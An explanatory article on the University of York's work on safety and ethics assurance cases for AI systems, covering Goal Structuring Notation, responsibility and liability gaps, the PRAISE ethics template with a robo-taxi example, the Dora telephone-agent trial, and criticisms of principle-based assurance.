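# The University of York's work on ethics assurance and responsibility for AI systems

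## Safety cases and York's programme to extend them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a stated context. Companies write safety cases for aircraft, oil platforms and medical technology, and regulators often read them before deciding whether a system may go into service. Since the late 2010s, a group at the University of York has worked on extending the method to artificial intelligence (AI). Its members include the safety engineers John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli, the philosopher Zoe Porter and the lawyer Phillip Morgan.

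Much of the group's work concerns safety in the ordinary sense, but two strands go beyond it. One concerns whether using an AI system would be ethically acceptable, and its main product is a template called PRAISE. The other concerns who is responsible, and in what sense, for what an AI system does. Both rely on assurance cases, which are arguments that a system has a property it ought to have. A safety case is an assurance case for safety.

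### How a safety case works

A safety case makes a company responsible for explaining why its system as a whole is safe. If a regulator only issues rules and checks compliance, a company can follow every rule without ever giving that explanation, and the rules cover only the hazards their writers thought of.

In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, the paper that presents PRAISE, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) name accidents and complexity as two things that pushed industries towards safety cases. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led the UK offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 requires a safety case because the electronics in cars and the supply chains behind them had grown so complicated.

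The document also matters after an accident. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for it. Before deployment, it sets out the risks and who must deal with them. If something goes wrong, lawyers can use it to work out how the risk came about and whether anyone fell short of a duty.

Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so in the 1990s engineers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing them. It builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument. At the top stands a goal, which is the main claim. A strategy explains how smaller claims support the main one, and each smaller claim rests either on further claims or on evidence. Suppose a company wants to inspect a bridge with a drone that flies itself. A very small argument might run:

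- Goal 1: The drone is acceptably safe for inspecting this bridge while the road below is closed.
- Strategy: Argue that the company has found every significant hazard and controlled each one.
- Goal 2: The list of hazards is complete. Evidence: the record of a hazard review with pilots and bridge engineers.
- Goal 3: The drone will not hit the maintenance crew. Evidence: results of test flights around dummies.
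- Goal 4: If the drone loses power, it will come down inside the closed area. Evidence: drop tests and wind calculations.

Because the context is part of the claim, Goal 1 no longer covers the flight if the road opens, however good the test results are. With this layout, a reviewer can also accept all the evidence and still object, for instance by arguing that a single meeting is weak support for Goal 2.

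An argument like this is defeasible, meaning that new information can undermine its conclusion even if all the original evidence was accurate. If nesting falcons attack the drone on its second day, the results of the test flights and drop tests still stand, but Goal 2 turns out to be false and Goal 1 loses part of its support. The company then has to repair the argument or stop flying. A safety case gives good reasons for confidence rather than proof, and people have to maintain it for as long as the system is in use.

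### What AI changes

Safety engineers have usually been able to assume that a machine stays the way they built it. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) describes the traditional process, in which engineers draw a boundary around the system, list the dangerous things it might do, rank the risks, add safety functions and test the result. A certifier can examine one car or aircraft and expect others of the same design to behave the same way. But if a system keeps learning after release, two copies of the same design can come to behave differently. Engineers may then struggle to tell whether a fault lies in the design or in what the copy has learned.

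Freezing the model before release removes this worry, but it doesn't close what Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the semantic gap, the distance between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Nobody can write down everything that might happen on a city street. Engineers can use machine learning to train the system on examples instead, but then they have to show that what it learned matches what they meant. Burton and colleagues describe an image classifier that gives an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it gives the object a 26% chance of being a pedestrian and a 67% chance of being a road sign. So far manufacturers have coped mostly by limiting what the system does, for example by keeping it to mapped districts or having a human supervise.

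These are difficulties in showing that a system is safe. York's two extensions start from problems that would remain even if engineers solved them.

A safe system can still be wrong to use. It may reproduce stereotypes from its training data, misuse personal information, or bring overall benefits while placing the risk on a vulnerable minority. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) studied Dora, an automated voice agent that telephones hospital patients, most often after cataract surgery. Although they judged Dora safe and found that patients liked its convenience, they were concerned about its effect on clinicians' autonomy. A safety case has no natural place for that concern. PRAISE is York's attempt to make room for such concerns by organising an assurance case around principles borrowed from medical ethics.

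The second problem is that when a machine takes over decisions people used to make and hurts someone, it can be unclear whether anybody is responsible.

### Gaps, sinks and many hands

On an account that goes back to Aristotle, a person is morally responsible for something only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Ignorance due to carelessness does not excuse them. A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm and no person or institution seems to meet these conditions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the term into the debate in 2004, arguing that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take on responsibility for them.

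In their 2018 paper, Porter and colleagues divided the gap into a causal part, which is weaker control over what a system can do, and an epistemic part, which is weaker control over how it does it. For a self-driving car, building the ability to overtake is a matter of causal control, and understanding how the car will use that ability is a matter of epistemic control. Engineers have good control of both kinds over conventional machinery. Machine learning weakens causal control because a system's abilities may change with experience. It weakens epistemic control even more because engineers often cannot explain how the system gets from input to output. Porter and colleagues admit that the two parts are hard to separate, and a system that develops new behaviour through its own learning seems to involve both.

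*Mind the Gaps* replaces the what-and-how wording with the plainer conditions of control and knowledge, and discusses the responsibility gap alongside two others. Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the complexity and unpredictability of both the system and its environment, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

| | Semantic gap | Responsibility gap | Liability gap |
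|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | The conditions for a complete specification | The conditions for moral responsibility | The conditions for civil liability |
| When it arises | Design | All phases | All phases |
| Whom it concerns | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, operator and user | Manufacturer, operator and user |
| The danger | Acceptable safety is under-specified | No one is morally accountable | The victim bears the loss |

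Comparing a person with a machine shows the liability gap. Suppose a hospital porter carelessly runs a trolley into a visitor. Under English law the visitor can sue both the porter and the hospital, which is vicariously liable for its employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. Now suppose a robot pushes the trolley and makes the same mistake. A robot is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a civil wrong for which the hospital would be vicariously liable. The visitor would have to prove that the hospital itself was careless, perhaps in choosing or maintaining the robot, or else sue the manufacturer. Product liability law doesn't require the visitor to prove fault, but the manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, which may well be the case with a machine that keeps learning.

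Burton and colleagues object that this rewards employers for replacing staff with machines even when the machines are more dangerous. They propose a statute that would treat the machine as if it were a person, solely to make its user liable. Parliament had already dealt with self-driving vehicles separately, in a 2018 Act that makes the insurer liable.

Burton and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy for the responsibility gap, in which design teams use reflective equilibrium. This means working back and forth between judgements on particular cases and general principles until the two are consistent. A team might consider whether a car should cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, and revise either its answer or its principles. The manufacturer would then have a clearer idea of what it intends. Burton and colleagues accept that this method doesn't address harms that arise from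 events after the design stage. It also improves knowledge more than control, because agreeing on what the car should do at the white line does not guarantee that a trained network will do it.

Porter later moved away from this picture. In her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) grants that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when the harm occurs, but denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. She attributes the harm to the people who took part in the decision to hand the task over, both the user on the spot and those who designed and approved the system for that use. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk they imposed on others. The disagreement is over whether responsibility requires control at the time of the harm, or whether a deliberate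 decision to give up control is enough. Porter's answer closes the gap, but it holds careful people to a standard that she describes as strict.

Ryan and colleagues reject an argument by Munch, Mainz and Bjerring that a responsibility gap can be good because it spares individuals from unfair blame and from the burden of deciding. They argue that leaving responsibility unclear exposes people to unfair blame and makes accidents harder to learn from.

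A liability sink is a person, usually the nearest human operator, who is unfairly held legally liable for faults that others caused. AI Clinician, a system that Burton and colleagues discuss, shows how a doctor could become one. It recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive care patients with sepsis. It uses only the electronic record, so it may suggest more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. The doctor makes the final decision, but gains little from the system if they work out every answer independently. If they accept its advice without question, the system is in effect making the decision. If a patient dies after bad advice, a court might find that the doctor was wrong to rely on it, which would make the doctor a liability sink. If the court finds the reliance reasonable, the doctor was not negligent, and the family may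 face a liability gap instead.

Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find out who is responsible, so some people escape blame they deserve and others are blamed unfairly. AI adds data suppliers, model developers and data scientists to the usual engineers, managers, operators and regulators. The problem can look like the responsibility gap, because nobody steps forward in either case, but the two call for different treatment. A good record of who was supposed to do what should help when the responsible people exist but can't be identified. If nobody met the conditions of responsibility, the record will only confirm that. This is one reason York's later work begins by separating the meanings of responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes four.

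### Who organised and paid for the work

Most of this research grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which began with other priorities. The programme was York's response to a review published in October 2016 by Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, which found gaps in the assurance and regulation of robotics and autonomous systems. According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, it cost £12 million, ran from 2018 to 2023, funded 26 demonstration projects and published 169 peer-reviewed papers. Kelly's early presentation, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, gives the funding as £10 million from the Foundation and about £2 million from York. It also lists fourteen critical barriers to assurance, including validation and handover between machine and human, but neither ethics nor responsibility is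 among them.

The successor body, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), announced its launch in April 2024. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes it as a £10 million partnership on its *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page, which also lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. If that grant covers both the CfAA and its predecessor, as the dates suggest, the Foundation cannot have given the CfAA £10 million in new money.

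The work also received public research money. In November 2021 York announced a £700,000 award for a legal and moral framework for tracing responsibility behind autonomous systems. That description fits Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a project funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council under grant EP/W011239/1. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* credits only this grant, while *Evidencing responsibility* credits both the grant and CfAA. The ethics work drew on the same grant, which the PRAISE paper by Porter and colleagues and the Dora study by Kaas and colleagues both credit alongside AAIP. Three of the Dora study's six authors work for Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. The earlier *Mind the Gaps* credits AAIP with partial support.

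Nearly all of this work concerns machines built for a particular job, such as driving or advising on treatment, and Ryan and colleagues explicitly exclude general-purpose models. York researchers have since written about safety cases for the most capable of those models, known as frontier AI, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper comes from a doctoral training centre funded by UK Research and Innovation.

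## How to build an ethics assurance case

PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance, is an argument pattern, a reusable template for arguments about different systems. In the PRAISE paper, Porter and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary robo-taxi service whose driverless cars carry passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

The four principles that PRAISE takes from medical ethics are:

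- Beneficence: using the system should benefit the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: using it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: using it should respect people's capacity to live and act on their own reasons.
- Justice: the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should fall fairly across everyone affected.

A fifth principle, transparency, supports these four. Public and private bodies published well over 80 sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, and the four cover many of the values that recur in them. The four principles' record in medicine also suggests that people without training in philosophy can use them. Porter and colleagues don't claim that only these principles would work.

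A team of specialists and people the system would affect work together to fill in a template supplied by York, and they may find reasons to change it. According to the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, engineers, developers, operators and regulators could all use it to justify or challenge a claim. PRAISE is also one of three York methods behind the BIG argument, a broader approach to AI safety cases described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

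### The top claim

The team begins with the top claim, labelled HG1 (H for highest, G for goal). The claim is that using the robo-taxi service for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. It is about use because judging use includes judging design. Even a considerate operator cannot make the service acceptable if the manufacturer built the cars unethically. Good design is not enough either, since a careless operator can misuse a well-built car.

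Five pieces of context specify what HG1 means: the definition of "ethically acceptable" (HC1), the purpose (HC2), the usage (HC3), a description of the system and how much it does without human involvement (HC4), and the setting, including the local population and typical traffic (HC5).

Below HG1 the argument has this shape:

- HG1: Using the service will be ethically acceptable.
  - JG1 (justice): The distribution of benefits, tolerable residual risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy is equitable.
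    - BG1 (beneficence): The service benefits the groups that the team has identified as beneficiaries.
    - NG1 (non-maleficence): The service does not cause unjustified harm to the groups at risk.
    - AG1 (autonomy): The service does not unduly constrain the autonomy of the people most directly exposed to it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned measures to reduce it.

PRAISE places justice directly under the top claim because it defines using a system as ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. To know whether they could, stakeholders need to compare what they would gain and lose with what everyone else would. This comparison requires both benefits and harms, so the team completes the three lower arguments first and then brings their results together under justice.

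### What counts as a reasonable rejection

The definition comes from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that an act is wrong on this theory if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle because of what it would do to them, but a reasonable person drops the objection if every alternative would put a greater burden on someone else. For example, a passenger couldn't reasonably reject a low speed limit for adding two minutes to the trip if faster cars would injure pedestrians.

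An actual complaint does not defeat the case, since anyone can object to anything, and a lack of complaints does not establish it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) explains that it is reasonable for a person to do what they have sufficient reason to do, given the relevant considerations, which here include other people's reasons as well as their own. He somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality depends on an actual or hypothetical agreement. Porter and colleagues write that hypothetical agreement among rational people makes a decision acceptable, whereas for Scanlon the reasons make it acceptable.

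Scanlon tests general principles, whereas PRAISE applies the test to a single deployment. One firm whose cars film the street may intrude very little on a pedestrian, but a principle that allowed every firm to film the street would expose the same person to constant filming. Scanlon counts such cumulative burdens. He also counts people's interest in being confident that nobody will invade their privacy, whether or not anybody does. A team that thinks only about its own cars could miss both concerns.

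John Rawls had a different way of making people take account of one another. He imagined them choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be. Someone who might be a taxi driver has a selfish reason to protect taxi drivers. In Scanlon's version, people know who they are, but they want a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reject.

Porter and colleagues accept that both pictures are fictions and choose Scanlon's for practical reasons. They doubt that people in a meeting can reason as if they had forgotten their own position. It seems more realistic to them to give everyone a shared aim, and they recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, attend to hold people to it.

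### Benefits

For the beneficence argument, the team lists the groups that could benefit. In the robo-taxi example these are passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers who develop and run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. Passengers might get cheaper and more convenient travel, pedestrians might get safer streets and cleaner air, and the companies would mostly gain money.

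For each benefit to each group, the team has to show what kind of benefit it is (BG5), how likely it is (BG6) and how much it matters to that group (BG7). It also has to show that the group will keep receiving the benefit for as long as the service runs (BG4), which requires monitoring. To show how likely a benefit is, the team needs empirical evidence, perhaps from trials. Nobody has a standard way to measure how much a benefit matters, so the team may have to ask passengers how much they value a shorter journey.

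This is more than developers usually have to do. Kaas and colleagues observe that emerging regulation does not generally require anyone to show that an AI system brings benefits in practice. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The results go into a benefits table (Porter and colleagues call it a matrix) that shows who gains what.

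### Harms

The non-maleficence argument follows the same steps. For each hazard and each group, the team establishes the kind of hazard (NG5), its likelihood (NG6) and its severity (NG7), and shows that the operator will control it throughout the life of the service (NG4).

The range of harms is much wider than in a traditional safety case. A robo-taxi might hit someone, but it might also make pedestrians anxious or record them without their consent. If the training data contain too few examples of some groups who live in the city, the car may pose a greater danger to them. The team also has to consider lost livelihoods, exploitation in the supply chain and environmental damage. Discrimination is usually classed as an injustice, but Porter and colleagues treat it as a harm for practical reasons and return to fairness later.

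NG1 rules out only unjustified harm, because almost every activity carries some risk. Driving to the shops puts other people in danger, yet a careful driver does nothing wrong. A risk may be justifiable because it is small and unlikely, because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits in that setting are overriding. The team records the risks that remain in a residual risk table.

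The paper lists human taxi drivers among the groups at risk but not among the beneficiaries, and the team will have to address that in the justice argument. Porter and colleagues also leave open how far the lists should extend. The lists might include the miners who dig up minerals for the cars' electronics, the workers who label training images, and future generations. A short list is easier to manage, but the team could then approve a service whose worst effects fall on people they never considered.

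### Autonomy

The autonomy argument covers fewer people, whom Porter and colleagues call "autonomy risk-bearers". They are the people close to the system: passengers, pedestrians, residents, other road users (including taxi drivers) and workers directly affected by the system's production. The argument deals only with constraints on autonomy, so if the service lets a blind passenger travel alone for the first time, the team enters that in the benefits table.

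Some constraints affect rational control, which concerns people's ability to form their own beliefs and preferences, and whether the system acts on considerations they would accept. Four claims cover it:

- AG5: The service does not unduly nudge or coerce people. An app that steered passengers towards shops that pay the operator might break this rule.
- AG6: It does not deceive or misinform them.
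- AG7: It responds to the features of a situation that they would want it to respond to. A lone passenger at night may not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party.
- AG8: People can give informed consent, with a real chance to agree or opt out. Pedestrians can hardly sign a form before crossing the road, so a trustworthy regulator may have to consent for them.

Physical control (AG9) is the ability to stop or avoid a car that is going wrong. An emergency button does not give passengers this control if they cannot reach it, don't know what it does or have no time to press it. Where nobody can safely take over, the car should stop by itself. People can have one kind of control without the other. For example, a passenger with a working emergency brake may still believe false information about the route, and a well-informed pedestrian may be unable to get out of the way.

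The team enters the remaining constraints in an autonomy table. PRAISE has no fixed test for when a constraint is "undue", so the team has to argue whether each constraint is undue and can reconsider the question under the principle of justice.

### Justice

The team now has three tables and must decide whether the overall distribution is equitable. An equitable distribution treats people fairly in light of existing injustices and differences between groups, so the shares need not be equal. The team removes forbidden combinations (JG3), checks that the service does not entrench existing inequalities (JG4), and seeks agreement on what remains (JG5).

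JG3 contains three rules. No group may bear risk without receiving any benefit. Any group that bears risk and receives only a minimal benefit must be compensated. Nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained.

The idea comes from Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), which uses three roles: being exposed to risk, benefiting and making the decision. PRAISE replaces the decision-maker with the person whose autonomy is at stake. As a result, none of PRAISE's three rules directly forbids a company from making the decision and taking the profit while others carry the risk, if they get enough in return.

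The table below combines the three tables for four groups. All its figures are invented, on the assumption that the operator breaks even in the first year. The last column shows what would happen if passengers paid a levy to compensate the drivers.

| Group | Benefit | Harm or residual risk | Constraint on autonomy | Money per week, no levy | Money per week, £1.70 levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
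| 10,000 passengers | Cheaper travel | Small risk of a crash | Cannot steer, but can stop the car | +£2 each | +£0.30 each |
| Pedestrians | Slightly fewer collisions | Cameras film them | Cannot opt out | £0 | £0 |
| 200 taxi drivers | None | Lost fares | No say in the decision | −£80 each | +£5 each |
| Operator | Experience and reputation | Legal claims after a crash | Not applicable | £0 | £0 |
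| Total | | | | +£4,000 | +£4,000 |

Without the levy, passengers gain £20,000 a week and drivers lose £16,000. The case fails because the drivers only lose, although total benefits exceed total costs by £4,000. Even if the operator counted the slightly safer streets as a benefit to drivers, who also walk on them, that benefit would be minimal and JG3 would still require compensation.

The levy raises £17,000, or £85 for each driver. Everyone in the money columns now breaks even or gains, although the total has not changed. The pedestrians still gain very little in return for being on camera, so the operator might pay for better crossings or blur people's faces. If a team cannot remove a forbidden combination by changing the design, the surroundings or the way the operator uses the cars, deploying the service as described would not be ethically acceptable.

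The result fits how contractualists compare objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they weigh one person's reasons against another's and do not let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. A driver's objection to losing £80 is stronger than a passenger's objection to paying £1.70, however many passengers there are. The veil of ignorance could give a different answer. Someone who knew only that they would be one of these 10,200 passengers and drivers could expect to gain about 39p a week without the levy, and might accept the risk of being a driver. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would choose more cautiously.

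The total still matters because it limits how much compensation is possible. If there were only 5,000 passengers, they would gain £10,000 a week in total and the drivers would lose £16,000, so the passengers could not fully compensate the drivers without ending up worse off themselves.

Harms that money cannot repair are harder to deal with. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a choice between giving one person 40 more years of life and giving five more years each to that person and a million others. Comparing complaints one by one seems to favour giving one person the 40 years, and Parfit thought that was clearly wrong. A robo-taxi service could raise a similar problem if it prevented many minor injuries but caused a few serious ones to different people. PRAISE has no rule for when complaints can be added together, so the team would have to use its judgement.

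Passing JG3 is not enough, because a group can do well on average while some of its members do badly. Under JG4, the team might find that wheelchair users gain nothing because they cannot get into the cars. Low-income residents might have to go further to find affordable transport if the new service displaces the old one. Even the levy could be unfair if it charges poor passengers as much as rich ones.

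At JG5, the specialists meet the affected groups or their trusted representatives to judge the whole distribution. They use reflective equilibrium, the back-and-forth method that Burton and colleagues proposed for design teams. The participants start from the three tables, including any changes made so far. They compare their intuitions about particular worries with ethical principles and with technical, legal and financial facts, then propose adjustments. They finish when everyone can endorse the distribution without further changes or compromises they find unpalatable.

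For the robo-taxi, agreement might depend on several promises. The council would publish air quality data and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed standard. The developer and operator would guarantee passengers' privacy, and someone would retrain the taxi drivers or find them other work. Planners would adapt the area for vulnerable pedestrians, and the team would consult residents again about whether the cars were pushing them to change their daily habits.

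A powerful company could ruin this process by rejecting every proposal that reduced its profit. Porter and colleagues therefore want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented. (One passage of their paper assigns this discussion to JG4, but this is plainly an error for JG5.) If Scanlon is right that reasons matter more than agreement, an agreement between representatives is only evidence that the distribution is acceptable. Tired or badly informed representatives might accept terms that the drivers they speak for could reasonably reject.

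### Transparency

Porter and colleagues value transparency for what it helps people do, so its only role is to support the other arguments. Transparency can also do harm. A developer can hide bad intentions by disclosing too much information, a company can use data about passengers against them, and published details can help an attacker.

The transparency argument covers the decisions people made about the system and how the system works. For both, Porter and colleagues borrow four standards from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. People should get the right amount of information, and it should be true, relevant and clear.

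Suppose heavy rain is degrading a robo-taxi's sensors. The car might warn a remote operator that it will make an emergency stop unless conditions improve or a person takes over. Without that warning, the operator would have no real physical control, so the warning supports AG9. If the whole fleet keeps failing to hand over control in certain places, investigators need records of why engineers included or changed particular training data. Those records help them decide whether the developer managed the risk properly, which is part of the non-maleficence argument.

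## How to judge an ethics assurance case

Porter and colleagues list three signs that would show PRAISE works. A team should be able to fill in the template for a real system, doing so should reveal ethical issues that other methods miss, and it should lead to concrete changes that make the system's effects fairer. In the longer run, they hope people will welcome systems with an ethics assurance case more readily than those without one. So far the evidence comes from one trial, the study of the telephone agent Dora.

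### The Dora trial

Dora rings patients and holds the routine conversation that a clinician would otherwise have. Patients need only an ordinary phone. Software turns their speech into text, works out what they mean, chooses a reply and speaks it. Patients whose answers suggest a complication then talk to a clinician.

Dora already had a good record when the trial began. In a cataract study that Kaas and colleagues cite, it flagged 94% of the patients an eye doctor would have flagged and cleared 86% of those the doctor would have cleared. In a review of 1,015 calls from routine use, patients completed 742, and 445 of those patients no longer needed an appointment, which is 60% of completed calls but 44% of all calls. The 273 incomplete calls matter for an ethics case because some of those patients may struggle with the telephone.

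Kaas and five co-authors worked through PRAISE in four workshops. Three of the six were from Ufonia, which makes Dora, and the other three were from York and had helped write the PRAISE paper. All six therefore had a stake in either the product or the method. They planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators later.

The workshops produced long lists of benefits and risks, including these:

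| Group | Benefits | Risks and constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Consistent follow-up, convenience, no travel costs | Missed complications, bias against some speakers, pressure to change how they talk |
| Clinicians | Fewer repetitive calls, more time for skilled work | Less practice for trainees, unclear liability, little say in using Dora |
| Healthcare providers | Lower costs, better use of staff | Trouble connecting IT systems, legal risk, complaints |
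| Ufonia | Profit and reputation | Changing regulation, possible losses |

The risks to clinicians were the main surprise. Dora takes over dull work, but if it handles all the easy cases, doctors may see only difficult ones and burn out faster. Individual clinicians usually can't refuse to use Dora because their hospital decides for them. They can step in before Dora receives its list of patients, but they have less control once the calls begin. More control would take more time, and much of Dora's advantage comes from ringing up to 80 patients at once. Kaas and colleagues feared that the frontline clinician could become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control.

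Some patients could also lose out, because Dora does not suit people who can't speak English or who have a cognitive impairment. They may still benefit indirectly from shorter waits. In one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up was six weeks before Dora, and the target afterwards was three to four. Kaas and colleagues still thought that some of these patients might receive worse care than others.

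The team found no clear case of the role combinations that PRAISE forbids, but it reached this result by assuming that the constraints on autonomy were not "undue", a question it had left open for clinicians. An undue constraint on someone who bears risk is itself a forbidden combination, so the team assumed part of what it needed to show.

Participants in the last workshop suggested letting patients choose a human caller or giving them a number to ring with concerns. They also suggested that hospitals spell out who is responsible for what and give clinicians more training, and that hospitals or Ufonia press for clearer law. Kaas and colleagues do not report that anyone made these changes.

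The trial gives moderate support for the first of the three signs. The team got through every part of the template, but found the work challenging and did not finish a case. Support for the second sign is weaker. Kaas and colleagues believe that they might have overlooked clinicians' autonomy without PRAISE, but they did not compare it with another method, and a few interviews with clinicians might have revealed the same problem. The third sign requires changes that improve fairness, but the trial produced only proposals.

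York has published no final results that would fill these gaps. In August 2026 its PRAISE page still listed Dora as the only application, and no independent team is known to have used PRAISE. Dora has spread since the study, when it was in 12 NHS trusts. SBRI Healthcare, a programme that supports new health technology, now reports 16 trusts and regions and more than 75,000 consultations.

### Objections to principles

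In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Luke Munn calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He means that their terms are vague, engineers ignore them at work, and companies face no consequences for breaking them. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE explains its terms and gives people a way to discuss conflicts between principles. It also allows for the detailed work Munn prefers, such as checking where training data came from. On enforcement, they expect regulators to make more use of ethical frameworks when deciding what to approve.

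The Dora trial helps answer the charge of isolation, since a developer's own staff did much of the work. It does less to answer the other two. The participants could not say what makes a constraint "undue" in a hospital, which is the sort of vagueness Munn criticizes. PRAISE also gives nobody the power to make a hospital act on what a team finds. A safety regulator can refuse to let a system into service, but no regulator is known to require a PRAISE case.

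Casuists, who hold that people should judge hard cases by comparing them with clearer ones, raise a different objection. Stephen Toulmin, a casuist whose model of argument underlies GSN, thought that relying on principles could override people's feeling for what a situation demands. Porter and colleagues answer that the two ways of thinking can work together, and that PRAISE is meant as a starting point for judgement, not a checklist.

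Some evidence supports the casuists. *The four principles*, a 2012 study, measured how much weight people gave to principles of medical ethics in general, then had them judge particular scenarios. People gave avoiding harm about twice the weight of any other principle, but the weights did not predict their choices in the scenarios. The result is not decisive, because the scenarios may not have set the principles against each other clearly enough. It also only slightly weakens the case for PRAISE, which is applied to one deployment at a time. But it is a reason to ask patients whether they would want Dora to phone them after their own operation, and not just how much they value convenience.

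The Dora team reasoned from comparable cases. It noted that NHS patients can often opt out of a treatment or service without ever having opted in, and concluded that Dora's limited form of consent was perhaps not an undue constraint. This reasoning is sensible, but it could lead a team to excuse a new system because it is no worse than a bad existing practice.

### What a team can measure, and whom it counts

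No agreed measure exists for psychological harm, lost privacy or limits on autonomy. Porter and colleagues call this the main practical limitation of PRAISE. They suggest that teams record their uncertainty in the three tables and consider it when they discuss fairness.

Better measures would not remove the difficulty because, as Kaas and colleagues point out, a patient's health and a doctor's professional skill have no common scale, such as money, on which a team could rank them. Some comparisons are easy without one. A contact number costs a hospital little and could matter a great deal to a worried patient who lives alone. But if Dora made patients slightly healthier and trainees slightly less skilled, two careful teams might fill in the same template and reach opposite conclusions. *From AI Principles to AI Assurance* (Cross, Gutmann and colleagues, 2025) identifies reliability and consistency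 as critical challenges for audits based on principles. PRAISE has had only one trial, so nobody can tell how serious the problem is for it.

PRAISE does not fix how far up the supply chain or into the future to look, so each team has to decide for itself. The Dora team left out environmental damage for reasons of scope. Its four groups also did not include relatives who care for patients, or the workers behind the commercial speech software that Dora uses.

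No team can consider everyone, but it could list the groups it left out and give a reason for each. A reviewer could then challenge those exclusions like any other part of the argument.

### Whether agreement is enough

PRAISE relies on representatives of vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop a powerful company from dominating the final discussion. Porter and colleagues add that if powerful parties pushed through a decision that disadvantaged others, the people disadvantaged could reasonably reject it. That explains what would be wrong with the decision, but the company could still announce that everyone agreed. Whether these safeguards work depends largely on who chooses the representatives and who pays the ethicist.

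There is no sign that Ufonia steered the Dora workshops towards a flattering result. The published findings include awkward ones about clinicians and about patients who need extra support. Even so, Ufonia's staff and York's researchers could not determine by themselves what a frontline clinician might reasonably reject. If a hospital could easily issue a written statement of who answers for Dora's mistakes but chose not to, a clinician who faced blame as a result would have a strong objection, whether or not anyone at the workshops had thought of it.

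A team that invites a few patients at random could easily miss a serious objection that few patients share. Suppose one patient in 50 has such an objection, perhaps because of a speech impairment. If the team picks 12 patients at random, the chance that none of them has the objection is 0.98^12, or about 78%. The team would need 149 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one who does. It would do better to seek out people with speech impairments from the start.

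Agreement counts most when the participants understood the system, had something to lose and were free to refuse. Even then, a strong objection from someone who did not take part can outweigh it.

### Confirmation bias

Even if the meeting were perfectly fair, assurance cases would have another weakness, because a team that sets out to argue that a system is acceptable will tend to notice evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for this reason. A well-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case widely assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they missed serious hazards.

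PRAISE is open to the same bias because its top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable. It does make the team look for harms as well as benefits, and the Dora team found many harms. But the people who list the harms also decide whether those harms are tolerable. One remedy would be to give a second team the same evidence and ask it to argue that nobody should use the system.

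Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, also discuss bias in assurance cases and argue for "public reason", the idea that people should justify decisions in terms that others can accept. They warn that risk assessment can turn into a compliance exercise that one expert completes alone, and they propose involving many more people.

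### Letting participants shape the argument

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) grew out of what Christopher Burr and David Leslie had called "ethical assurance". PRAISE gives affected people a finished template, which they help to fill in and may revise, whereas Burr and Leslie want them to help design the argument itself. In workshops on digital mental health care, for example, the Alan Turing Institute asked participants which values mattered to them and used the findings to develop two argument patterns.

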